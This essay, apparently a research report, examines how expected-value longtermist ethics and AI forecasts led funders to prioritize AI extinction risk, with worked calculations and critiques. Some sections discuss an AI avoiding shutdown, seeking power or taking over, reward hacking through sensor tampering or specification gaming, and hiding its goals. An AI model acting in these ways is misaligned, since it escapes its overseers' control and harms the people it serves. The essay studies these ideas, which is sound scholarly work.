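# How aggregative consequentialism shaped which AI risks got prioritized

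## What it means to rank AI risks by expected value

Aggregative consequentialism combines two ethical claims. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong according to how good or bad its outcomes are. Aggregation means adding up benefits and harms across people, so that many small ones can outweigh a few large ones. Someone who accepts both can compare a malaria programme with an arms treaty by estimating what each does for everyone it affects and choosing the larger total. When the outcomes are uncertain, they can compare expected values, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

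EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A programme with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives therefore ranks level with one that is certain to save 100.

Much of the AI safety field developed among people who compared problems in this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was already calculating the value of humanity's possible future in 2003, and this group came to prioritize existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Critics argue that the ethics determined this priority, because summing value over enormous future populations drew money, researchers and eventually lawmakers towards extinction risk and away from biased software and surveillance. Defenders answer that the priority arose because advanced AI looked dangerous and hardly anyone was working on it. Testing these competing explanations requires knowing what the calculation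 assumes and where something other than ethics can change its result.

### Two grants

Suppose a donor can afford only one of two grants that cost the same. The numbers here are invented, except for one published estimate of the number of future lives.

Grant A ends a harm that takes 0.05 healthy years, or about 18 days, from each of 10 million people, so it saves 500,000 healthy years. Grant B lowers by one in a million the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive, who have an average of 40 years left. Its expected value is 8 billion × 40 × 0.000001, or 320,000 years, so Grant A ranks higher.

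The donor might also count people who will exist only if humanity survives. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) give 10¹⁶ as a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives. If each life lasts 80 years, a one-in-a-million chance of securing those lives adds 800 billion expected years to Grant B, making its total about 1.6 million times Grant A's.

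| What the donor assumes | Grant A (years) | Grant B (years) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count; B cuts the risk by one in a million | 500,000 | 320,000 | A |
| Only people alive now count; B cuts the risk by two in a million | 500,000 | 640,000 | B |
| 10¹⁶ future lives count too; B cuts the risk by one in a million | 500,000 | about 800 billion | B |

Grant B overtakes Grant A once the donor counts about 2.3 billion future people, which is far below 10¹⁶ and fewer than will be born in the next twenty years at present birth rates. The middle row matters just as much for the history of AI funding. A donor who thinks the grant cuts the risk by two in a million chooses B without counting any future people, and nobody can measure the difference between one in a million and two in a million. An outsider who sees only that the donor chose B cannot tell whether the donor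 held an unusual ethical view or had a slightly higher estimate of how much the grant cuts the risk.

### Four assumptions that people run together

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent, so a person can accept some and reject others. Four assumptions matter for the two grants.

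One is consequentialism itself, the claim that outcomes decide what is right. A donor who rejects it might think that whoever caused the harm in Grant A owes the victims a remedy, regardless of the totals. But rejecting it does not automatically favour Grant A, since most moral theories leave room for doing good where no stricter duty applies. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) separate which option has the most value from what we ought to do, and say they do not assume consequentialism. So a donor can choose grants by expected value and still believe in rights, promises and limits on what one may do for a good result.

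Summing across people is a further step that some consequentialists refuse to take. Without the sum, the donor compares individuals. One person in Grant A loses 18 days, while one person in Grant B faces a one-in-a-million chance of losing 40 years, an expected loss of 21 minutes. Contractualists, who hold that acts must be justifiable to each person affected, face a hard question about whether to compare the 18 days with 40 years or with 21 minutes. Under either comparison, the fact that 8 billion people share the risk doesn't strengthen the case for Grant B. Karri Heikkinen argues in a working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute that one's position on summing across people bears directly on whether the far future should be a global priority.

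The ranking also depends on whose well-being counts. On the total view, a world is better the more well-being it contains, including that of people who will exist only if we act in certain ways. On a person-affecting view, what matters is the well-being of people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper describes this second view as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives". A donor who holds it still counts the deaths of 8 billion people as a catastrophe but leaves out the 10¹⁶ possible future people, so Grant A again ranks higher. The total view most easily supports longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that other views can support it too. Some AI disasters would leave a large population living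 badly under a hostile system, and preventing those would improve lives without adding any.

Their argument does depend heavily on another assumption, that a year of life counts the same whenever it occurs. Suppose we instead discount each life in Grant B by 1 per cent for every year until its birth. At 130 million births a year, the whole future is then equivalent to 13 billion lives. Grant B still has the higher expected value, but by a factor of less than three.

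Risk neutrality means ranking options by expected value alone, with no extra weight on avoiding bad or useless results. A risk-neutral donor does not mind that Grant B changes nothing in 999,999 cases out of a million. The original *Worldview Diversification* essay, which the funder Open Philanthropy published in 2016, defends this attitude by arguing that a donor whose grants fail suffers no special penalty beyond having done no good, whereas an investor can go bankrupt. Someone who wants to be fairly sure of having helped will prefer Grant A. But Greaves and MacAskill note that a risk-averse person has more reason to insure against catastrophe if they give extra weight to the worst outcomes for the world rather than the worst outcomes for the grant.

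At the extreme, risk neutrality leads to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweighs any certain moderate good. Tarsney and Wilkinson also point out in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that if the future might be infinite, the expected total value of every option is infinite or undefined. The options then can't be ranked unless one gives up or repairs one of the principles behind the ranking.

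### How funders apply the idea

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good per unit of resources. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), MacAskill, who helped choose the movement's name in 2011, denies that it is utilitarianism under another name. Its working assumption is that well-being is what matters and that everyone's well-being counts equally, but it does not require people to sacrifice their own interests whenever others would gain more, and it does not hold that a good end justifies any means.

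Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and comes out of this movement. It compares causes by three criteria, which its *Strategic Cause Selection* describes as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention and money it gets from others. Tractability is how much progress extra funding could bring.

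Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the expected good per extra dollar, if importance is the good that would come from solving the whole problem, tractability is the share of the problem that a 1 per cent rise in spending would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage rise in spending that one more dollar represents. In practice, the funder uses the criteria as a rough guide, and it now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability. That shift favours problems with very high stakes and uncertain solutions, and extinction from AI is a very clear example.

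Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* page, which deals mostly with global health, shows risk neutrality in ordinary grantmaking. The funder looks for at least one year of healthy life, or an equivalent benefit, for every $50 it spends. It scores grants by social return per dollar, and accepts either a near-certain return of 3,000 times the money or a 10 per cent chance of 30,000 times, because the expected values match. Under the $50 rule, the invented Grant A is worth funding at a cost of up to $25 million. Grant B is worth up to $16 million if only present people are counted, and up to $40 trillion if 10¹⁶ future lives are included.

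No funder acts on a single expected-value figure, and Coefficient Giving explains why it does not try. In its current *Worldview Diversification* page, it concedes that different moral weights can completely reverse the ranking of causes, and that no amount of data will settle which weights are right. It therefore divides its money among several worldviews, including global catastrophic risk and global health, and accepts that it will not maximize by any single standard. This is a problem for the claim that a single expected-value ranking fixed the priorities of AI philanthropy. Expected-value calculations may well have decided how the catastrophic-risk budget was spent, but a different sort of judgement set the size of that budget.

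### AI safety and AI ethics

The money reached a research world that had already begun to split into AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety researchers focus on control of advanced AI and on catastrophe. They typically worry about misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. AI ethics researchers focus on fairness, accountability and present harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent machines, and AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Where a safety researcher blames a failure on a badly specified objective, an ethics researcher is more likely to blame a social system that reproduces old inequities at scale. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442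 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and found that the two sides were almost equal in size and that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties were between researchers on the same side.

The labels are less precise than that figure suggests. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define the field, explicitly or implicitly, as concerned mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems, but treats this as only one possible definition. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says that AI safety has since expanded, partly in response to critics, to include technical governance and the safety of whole systems. A grant for "AI safety" is therefore weak evidence that anyone had extinction in mind, and even weaker evidence that they were considering 10¹⁶ future lives.

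### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence is a document in which the person making a decision works through the expected-value calculation at the time. Holden Karnofsky wrote one for Open Philanthropy, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which uses both an expected-value framework and a forecast of at least a 10 per cent chance, within 20 years, of transformative AI (AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution). Such documents show that the reasoning was present, but not whether the framework or the forecast mattered to the decision. People also sometimes write down good reasons for choices they made for other reasons.

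The timing of funding helps separate the influence of ethics from that of forecasts, because the ethical arguments stayed much the same for years while forecasts about AI changed. If money arrived soon after forecasts changed, and nobody's ethics had changed, that suggests the new forecasts determined when it arrived. Ethics may still have mattered, since a donor who gave extinction no special weight might have read the same forecasts and done nothing.

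If people with utilitarian views rank AI extinction higher, that correlation does not show that the views caused the ranking, since the same friends and reading may have produced both. *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites a description of AI safety as a community with shared commitments, shared methods and overlapping funders. In such a community, it is hard to separate one influence from another with a survey. The political scientist Alan Jacobs argues in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories* (2011) that ideas are hard to measure, that nobody can observe the thinking that leads from an idea to a decision, and that these problems affect correlational methods most.

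Jennifer Hochschild, also a political scientist, proposes a better test in *How Ideas Affect Actions*, which is to find cases where a person's ideas would lead to one action and their interests to another, and see which action they take. For AI, the useful cases are people who reject the total view, or reject aggregation altogether, but share the forecasts. If they also put extinction first, the ethics was not necessary for that ranking, but if they mostly chose present harms, it probably had some influence.

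### The rival explanations

Beliefs about how soon advanced AI will arrive, and how dangerous it will be, are the most serious alternative to aggregative consequentialism as an explanation of which AI risks got prioritized. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) separates normative disagreements about research priorities, such as whether we owe more to people alive today or to the worst off, from empirical ones about the speed of progress, the severity of each harm and whether we can do anything useful now. It also shows how easily observers mistake one disagreement for another. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that the two sides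 really disagreed about how important and how tractable the work was at the time.

Donors' interests may also help explain which risks got prioritized. Coefficient Giving says that philanthropists tend to choose causes through familiarity, emotional connection or recent news. People who made fortunes in software know AI well and may own shares in the companies that build it. How this affects their priorities is less clear, since a shareholder might welcome talk of AI's immense power but fear the regulation that follows from it.

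Researchers also choose problems that suit their technical tastes. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, urges readers to pick a problem "whose language already feels like home". Someone who follows that advice may end up working on catastrophic risk because the problems can be stated as theorems, without having calculated any expected values. Taste explains researchers' choices better than funders' choices, because funders don't have to do the mathematics themselves.

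The last explanation is neglect by others. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving recalls in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that in 2015 the risks of advanced AI seemed underappreciated and very few people were thinking deeply about them. Neglect is only partly a rival explanation, because it is also one of the three criteria, and Greaves and MacAskill call it crucial to their own case. They are not sure the case would hold in a world that already spent 10 per cent of its income on the best long-term projects. But a donor of almost any ethical outlook has reason to prefer a field that few others are working in. As governments and companies move in, a donor drawn mainly by neglect should leave, while one drawn by the size of the stakes has a reason to stay.

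## The philosophical arguments that put extinction first

Donors drawn to a cause by the size of its stakes need a way to measure them. Philosophers, most of them at Oxford, devised one between 2003 and 2021. It began with a calculation about unused starlight that seemed at first to support developing technology as fast as possible.

### Why safety beats speed

In 2003 Nick Bostrom asked how much humanity loses in each century that it fails to settle the stars around it. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. On one published estimate, a civilization with advanced nanotechnology could run 10⁴² computer operations a second on the energy of a single star. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, or fewer. At those rates, the supercluster's stars could power about 10³⁸ or more simulated human minds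 at once.

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If a simulated life lasts about a century, each century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer per second. Bostrom also gave a more cautious estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could have a mind. It assumes that 10 billion biological humans would live around each star, so each second of delay means more than 10 trillion fewer lives.

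Bostrom argued that for a utilitarian, safety matters far more than faster technology, because extinction wastes much more than delay does. If a civilization could use the stars for a billion years, starting 10 million years late would lose 1 per cent of that time, while extinction would lose all of it. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom put the break-even delay at more than 10 million years because galaxies last for several billion. He concluded that for a utilitarian, maximizing expected well-being in practice means minimizing existential risk.

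The 10³⁸ figure doesn't affect the comparison between delay and extinction. Both waste the same stars, so the figure cancels out and only the length of the future matters. It does affect a donor's comparison of extinction risk with something like malaria.

Bostrom thought that many people who are not utilitarians should agree with him, provided they accept that value adds up across people and does not shrink with distance in time. He thought it was enough for one significant part of what matters to add up in this way, and that the conclusion could survive some discounting of the future. It cannot survive much, because at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year instead of 10 million. He also assumed that future lives would be worth living, and he reached a less one-sided answer for people who hold a person-affecting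 view.

### A millionth of a percentage point

Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom made the case counting only lives on Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ more lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is therefore worth 10⁸, or 100 million, lives in expectation.

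Bostrom put the potential at 10⁵² lives or more if space travel and computer minds are included. Even if that estimate had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he wrote, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times higher, but the error doesn't affect his argument because either number is far larger than what a donor could achieve by other means.

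Bostrom also borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might have a billion years ahead of them. He expected most people to think the opposite. Anyone who agrees with Parfit will see extinction as far worse than even a terrible disaster that leaves survivors.

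Bostrom proposed a rule he called maxipok, which says to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting from impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and he accepted that there are other moral ends. Existential catastrophe includes extinction, but also permanent stagnation and reaching full technological power in an irreparably bad form. An AI that kept people alive but took control of their future could produce either of the last two.

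Maxipok does not single out AI, though. In 2013 Bostrom listed machine intelligence beside biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology as likely sources of existential risk. He considered natural risks much smaller, because humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with new technologies.

He also denied that the lack of reliable probabilities was reassuring. When an expert analysis finds that a risk is negligible, the chance that the analysis is seriously wrong may be larger than the risk it reports. This argument pushes attention towards speculative dangers. Astronomers can count large asteroids, which leaves little room for a hidden error, but superintelligent machines do not exist yet, so their risk can't be estimated that way.

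Popular versions of the argument need hardly any arithmetic. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an article for general readers from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, proposes that civilization's first priority "should be to survive", because survivors can still solve their other problems. Readers can accept this reasoning without adding up future lives.

### Malaria nets against the far future

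Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the thesis that in the most important decisions people now face, the best options are all close to best for the far future and do most of their good there. As a rough upper limit on the good that money can do for people in the near future, they use insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then set a lower limit for the far future by estimating, on cautious assumptions, the benefit of whatever interventions they can find. The thesis holds if this lower limit is far above the bednet figure. They admit that something may beat bednets, but think their argument would survive even a large correction.

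The effects of most actions fade, so longtermist philosophers look for actions that could change which "persistent state" the world ends up in. A persistent state is a condition that the world tends to stay in once it enters, so the effect of such an action lasts as long as the state does. Extinction is the obvious example of a persistent state. Rule by a superintelligent AI may be another, since software can copy itself and does not age. Such an AI might seize power on its own, or an authoritarian leader might use it to crush all opposition and, before dying, hand control to a successor AI with the same ideology.

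The table gives their estimates of lives saved per $100 under three assumptions about how many people, or minds of similar moral importance, will exist in the future.

| Project | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
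| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. They also consider a figure of 10¹⁴, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years with 10 billion lives a century. At that figure, AI safety is the only one of the three far-future projects they compare that is expected to save more lives per dollar than bednets.

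AI safety is also the project with the weakest evidence. The asteroid estimate uses a known search cost and an estimated collision rate. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They cite expert opinion that tends to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1 to 10 per cent, and take 0.1 per cent over the coming century as a very cautious figure. They then estimate, based only on their own judgement, that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1 per cent of that risk.

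They describe a combination of beliefs under which the case would fail. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, the risk from AI is 0.001 per cent and $1 billion removes 0.001 per cent of that risk, then $100 spent on reducing it saves 0.001 lives, fewer than the same money would save if spent on bednets. They call this combination of beliefs unreasonable but acknowledge that the issue is contentious.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high and the best option breaks no serious moral rule and requires only a modest sacrifice. This takes them from a claim about what is most valuable to a claim about what people ought to do. They think giving to AI safety instead of malaria prevention meets these conditions. Philosophers who refuse to add up tiny benefits across many people can reject the step from value to obligation.

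### Why AI came top

Once a donor accepts these sums, the size of the future no longer helps in choosing between one extinction risk and another. The value of a project is roughly

lives at stake × probability of the catastrophe × share of that probability the project removes

and the lives at stake are the same whether an asteroid or an AI ends human history. The other two terms decide the order, and both are claims about the world.

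Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, published well-known estimates of existential risk in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the total chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, with AI at one in ten, climate change at one in a thousand, and asteroids and comets at one in a million. These were his own judgements, and only the asteroid figure had much data behind it. But a reader who trusted them would think AI 100 times as likely as climate change to destroy humanity's future, and 100,000 times as likely as an asteroid.

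Climate change was given lower priority for two further reasons. On Parfit's comparison, a disaster that leaves survivors is far less bad than extinction, so most of the harm that climate scientists warn about counts for little by comparison, even though it could kill a great many people. Climate change was also much less neglected than AI. Greaves and MacAskill name climate change and nuclear waste as the only two subjects on which societies already think centuries ahead. They found only one major foundation with a key focus on AI, Open Philanthropy, which was spending less than $30 million a year.

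Summing over future lives led people to prioritize extinction over malaria, and forecasts led them to prioritize AI over other extinction risks. The same ethics would have supported work on nanotechnology safety equally well if people had continued to believe that nanotechnology was the greater danger.

### If the danger never goes away

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad (2023) grants the total view and a broadly consequentialist approach but disputes the calculations.

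David Thorstad begins with Bostrom's estimate that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. That figure depends on lowering the risk that humanity dies out at any time in the next billion years, and nobody alive today controls most of that risk. For humanity to have even that small a chance (10⁻⁸) of lasting a billion years, the average risk per century must be below about two in a million. Ord put this century's risk at one in six. The seemingly tiny improvement therefore requires future centuries to be, on average, nearly 100,000 times safer than ours.

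What people can do is make this century safer. How much that is worth depends on what comes afterwards, since saving humanity from AI in 2050 achieves little if a pandemic kills everyone in 2150. Suppose that each century holds v lives, that the risk of extinction in every later century is r, and that a project lowers this century's risk by f. Over a very long future, the project adds this many expected lives:

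v × f ÷ r

The next table keeps Bostrom's billion lives per century and his millionth of a percentage point, but applies the reduction to this century alone.

| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 50 |
| 1 per cent | 1,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 10,000 |
| One in a million | about 10 million |
| None for a billion years | 100 million |

The more dangerous someone thinks the world will always be, the less value they should see in making one century safer. Most people expect the reverse. Thorstad remarks that many people on both sides may have been making arguments that support their opponents.

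Thorstad shows the effect on a published estimate of the value of biosecurity by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose figures Greaves and MacAskill also use for the pandemic row of their comparison. One of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models put the cost of saving a year of life at between $31 and $1,600. Thorstad assumes a total extinction risk of 20 per cent per century and counts only the risk that the spending removes this century. This raises the cost to between $60,000 and $3.1 million, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes.

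Longtermists can answer with the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Anyone who believes this can accept Ord's one-in-six estimate of the risk this century and still use the bottom rows of the table. Thorstad agrees that the hypothesis would rescue the argument but doubts that it is true.

Settling other planets would reduce extinction risk, because a local catastrophe could no longer kill everyone. But in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney (2020) calls the hypothesis that existential risk will fall plausible and highly speculative. He notes that nobody 200 years ago could have imagined the existential risks that worry people most today, and new ones may keep appearing. The hypothesis fits AI better than pandemics if Greaves and MacAskill are right that whoever controls superintelligence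 could hold power indefinitely, because a good outcome this century would then be harder for later events to undo.

### How many people will there be?

The estimates so far are of how many people Earth or the galaxy could support. Demographers, who estimate how many children people will actually have, expect far fewer. Most think world population will peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even with no catastrophe. MacAskill had used a figure of 5 × 10¹⁶ people to illustrate humanity's potential.

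With 30 billion future people, Greaves and MacAskill's calculation for AI implies that $100 saves 0.03 lives at their cautious 0.1 per cent risk, barely more than the 0.025 saved by bednets. At Ord's one-in-ten risk, the same $100 saves 3 lives, 120 times as many as bednets. A donor who expects an ordinary human future can still put AI well ahead, but only by accepting the higher risk forecasts.

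The demographers' forecasts may be wrong if groups that have many children come to make up more of the population, or if technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad doubts both, since fertility is falling even in the groups where it is highest, and washing machines, shorter working hours and fertility treatment have not stopped the decline so far.

A stronger reply is that an expected value averages over every possible future, and the biggest ones dominate the average. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a 0.01 per cent chance of humans filling the Milky Way adds at least 10³² to the expected number of future lives, whatever happens in the other 99.99 per cent of cases. Digital minds could raise the figure further, and their designers could program them to multiply, so we could not predict their numbers from human fertility. Thorstad accepts this but adds that people who value huge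 digital populations may have reason to protect them even when doing so harms human beings.

### Can anyone steer the far future?

Tarsney mainly asks whether anyone can predictably improve the far future, and he gives several reasons for doubt. Experts who forecast politics and economics often do little better than chance, and their accuracy falls the further ahead they look. In complex systems, a tiny difference today can become a huge one later. It is also hard to find anyone in history who foresaw the effects of their choices even a few centuries ahead.

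He builds these doubts into a model. Suppose a $1 million grant slightly raises the chance that civilization survives the next thousand years. Its benefit lasts until some later event makes the grant irrelevant. A war might kill the people it saved, or another intelligent species might have arisen to replace humanity anyway. If such events occur at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that the benefit is still there after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ. The grant's expected value is then

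EV = p × ∫ V(t) e⁻ʳᵗ dt

where p is the increase in the chance of survival, V(t) is the value of civilization per year at time t, and the integral adds up all the years until the universe can no longer support life. If humanity spreads outwards in every direction at a steady speed, it fills a growing sphere, so V(t) rises roughly with the cube of time. If humanity stays on Earth, V(t) levels off.

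The Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper's later version compares the survival grant with spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which buys 10,000 years of healthy life. If humanity settles the stars, the survival grant does more good as long as r is below 0.000135 a year, which means that its benefit needs an even chance of lasting about 5,000 years. Tarsney thinks this is plausible. If humanity stays on Earth, r has to be below 0.000000012, and the benefit needs an even chance of lasting nearly 60 million years. An Earth-bound civilization probably faces too many dangers for that.

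Tarsney chose pessimistic assumptions to make the objection as strong as possible, and relaxing them changes the results greatly. If the survival grant lowers near-term risk by at least one in ten billion and the future Earth holds 100 times as much value as today's, the grant is still the better choice with r as high as 0.006 a year, a limit 500,000 times less strict. Thorstad keeps Tarsney's expansion into space but has settlers spend a thousand years developing each colony before they move on, which makes the limit on r almost ten times stricter.

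Someone might also correctly predict that an effect will last but get its direction wrong. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, argue that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them, so the accidental effects of people's actions are more likely to be bad than good. They also doubt that concern for the far future will ever become permanent while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them. This doubt is also a problem for the time of perils hypothesis, because later generations would have to keep the risk low. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of AI safety work are very uncertain, but consider it too pessimistic to insist that the work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

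Uncertainty about the model itself helps the longtermist, because a very unlikely scenario can dominate the expected value if it contains enough lives. Many people find this disturbing. An example from the Global Priorities Institute assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to humanity settling the stars, a one-in-a-thousand chance to r then being no more than one in a million, and a one-in-a-million chance to computers around the average star running 10²⁵ lives at a time. The survival grant then beats public health by a factor of more than a hundred billion, even though the chance that all three assumptions hold is only one in a trillion if they are independent.

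### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Greaves and MacAskill test this sort of reasoning with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. This is the problem of fanaticism again, and most people feel that it is at least permissible to save the thousand. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their case to fail.

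The main defence of fanaticism is that the alternatives are worse. Greaves and MacAskill rely on a 2020 paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, whose argument works roughly as follows, with invented numbers. A 99 per cent chance of saving a million people seems better than saving 1,000 for certain, and a 98 per cent chance of saving a billion seems better still. If each step multiplies the payoff but lowers the probability by about 1 per cent of its current value, the chance of success falls to one in a trillion after some 2,750 steps. If every step is an improvement, and if "better than" carries over from each step to the next, the last gamble is better than saving 1,000 people for certain.

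Anyone who wants to avoid that conclusion while keeping "better than" consistent must reject one of the steps and say that, at some point, no payoff, however large, can make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. They show that it leads to extreme caution in other cases and can make the right choice depend on facts about distant parts of the universe that the choice cannot affect. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that fanaticism is the lesser problem, though they describe research on the alternatives as embryonic.

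They also deny that supporting AI safety requires fanaticism. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet for the ride. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, which is ten times the cyclist's risk of death.

That reply works better for governments than for ordinary donors. If the effect scales with the money, a gift of $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting catastrophe, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that few everyday decisions depend on such a small probability. Open Philanthropy's budget fell in between, since $30 million buys about a one-in-three-million chance on the same figures. These chances are 100 times larger for someone who accepts Ord's estimate of one in ten, so whether giving to AI safety is fanatical depends partly on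 how likely one thinks the catastrophe is.

### If the case for AI takeover is weaker than it looks

Forecasts put AI at the top of the list, so a flaw in them could matter as much as a flaw in the ethics. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines one of the two main arguments for existential risk from AI. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will all seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.

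Thorstad finds that people use this name for several different claims. Even if power would help most agents get what they want, it does not follow that most agents will pursue it, because agents have more than one goal. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank. Agents that do pursue power also may not want enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. An existential risk requires this much stronger claim, and Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not establish it.

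One argument for putting extinction first starts from misalignment. Developers cannot write down exactly what they want, so they reward a system for something close to it, and the system may exploit the difference. In one experiment, a simulated agent that scored points when it could see no dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad expects such errors to continue, but he sees no good argument that they will become so severe that a system would disempower humanity to reach its goal.

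As evidence, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give every living person a tumour to cure cancer faster. It refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence because an answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to what a more capable system would do with real power. Thorstad himself mentions the worry that a misaligned system would have a reason to hide its goals.

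Thorstad is more convincing on the mathematical version of the argument. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain class of simplified environments, an ideal agent would avoid being switched off under most ways of assigning value to its possible futures, because being switched off would leave it with only one future instead of many. Thorstad replies that a count of possible values is weak evidence of which values training will produce. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could rob, blackmail or murder her, or help her across. The larger number of bad options does not make a decent person likely to choose one.

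Even if he is right, he has shown only that these arguments are incomplete, and a longtermist can assign a 0.1 per cent risk without a proof. The authoritarian leader in Greaves and MacAskill's other scenario could do permanent damage even with an AI that never seeks power for itself.

Thorstad concludes that doubts about AI risk may make it more attractive to work on poverty, global health or climate change. How much doubt it takes to change the ranking depends on how many future people one expects. In the most cautious of Greaves and MacAskill's three sets of estimates, work on AI safety is 4,000 times as cost-effective as bednets, so the risk from AI would have to fall from their 0.1 per cent to below one in four million before bednets ranked higher. In the other two sets, pandemic preparedness ranks above AI safety only if the risk from AI falls below one in five million. Finding gaps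 in an argument cannot justify that much confidence that AI is safe. If only 30 billion more people will ever live, however, AI safety is just 20 per cent more cost-effective than bednets on the same 0.1 per cent forecast, and a donor with even mild doubts about the risk would do more good by buying bednets.

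## What funders wrote about their reasons

Holden Karnofsky recommended funding bednets for years before he recommended funding AI safety. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. One of its projects later became Open Philanthropy. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the best-known organization working on the risks of advanced AI, but in 2016 he announced that Open Philanthropy would make those risks a major priority. His detailed explanations of both positions help show what changed.

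### The case for AI in 2016

Karnofsky assessed AI against the funder's three criteria. He called it an outlier on importance because he could think of nothing else that seemed as likely to transform the world within 20 years and whose best and worst outcomes were so far apart. He thought the stakes were so much higher than in the funder's work on US policy that they more than made up for AI having only a 10 per cent chance of mattering in that time. He mentioned that misuse might have permanent effects, but he didn't base any calculation on the number of future lives.

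Neglect was easier to show, since most of the few organizations working on the problem had ties to effective altruism and their staff had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. Tractability had long been his main reservation, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and early work could easily be futile. He changed his mind partly because of the 20-year forecast and partly because researchers had described technical problems they could start on at once. One was how to keep a system that learns from rewards from tampering with the sensor that reports them.

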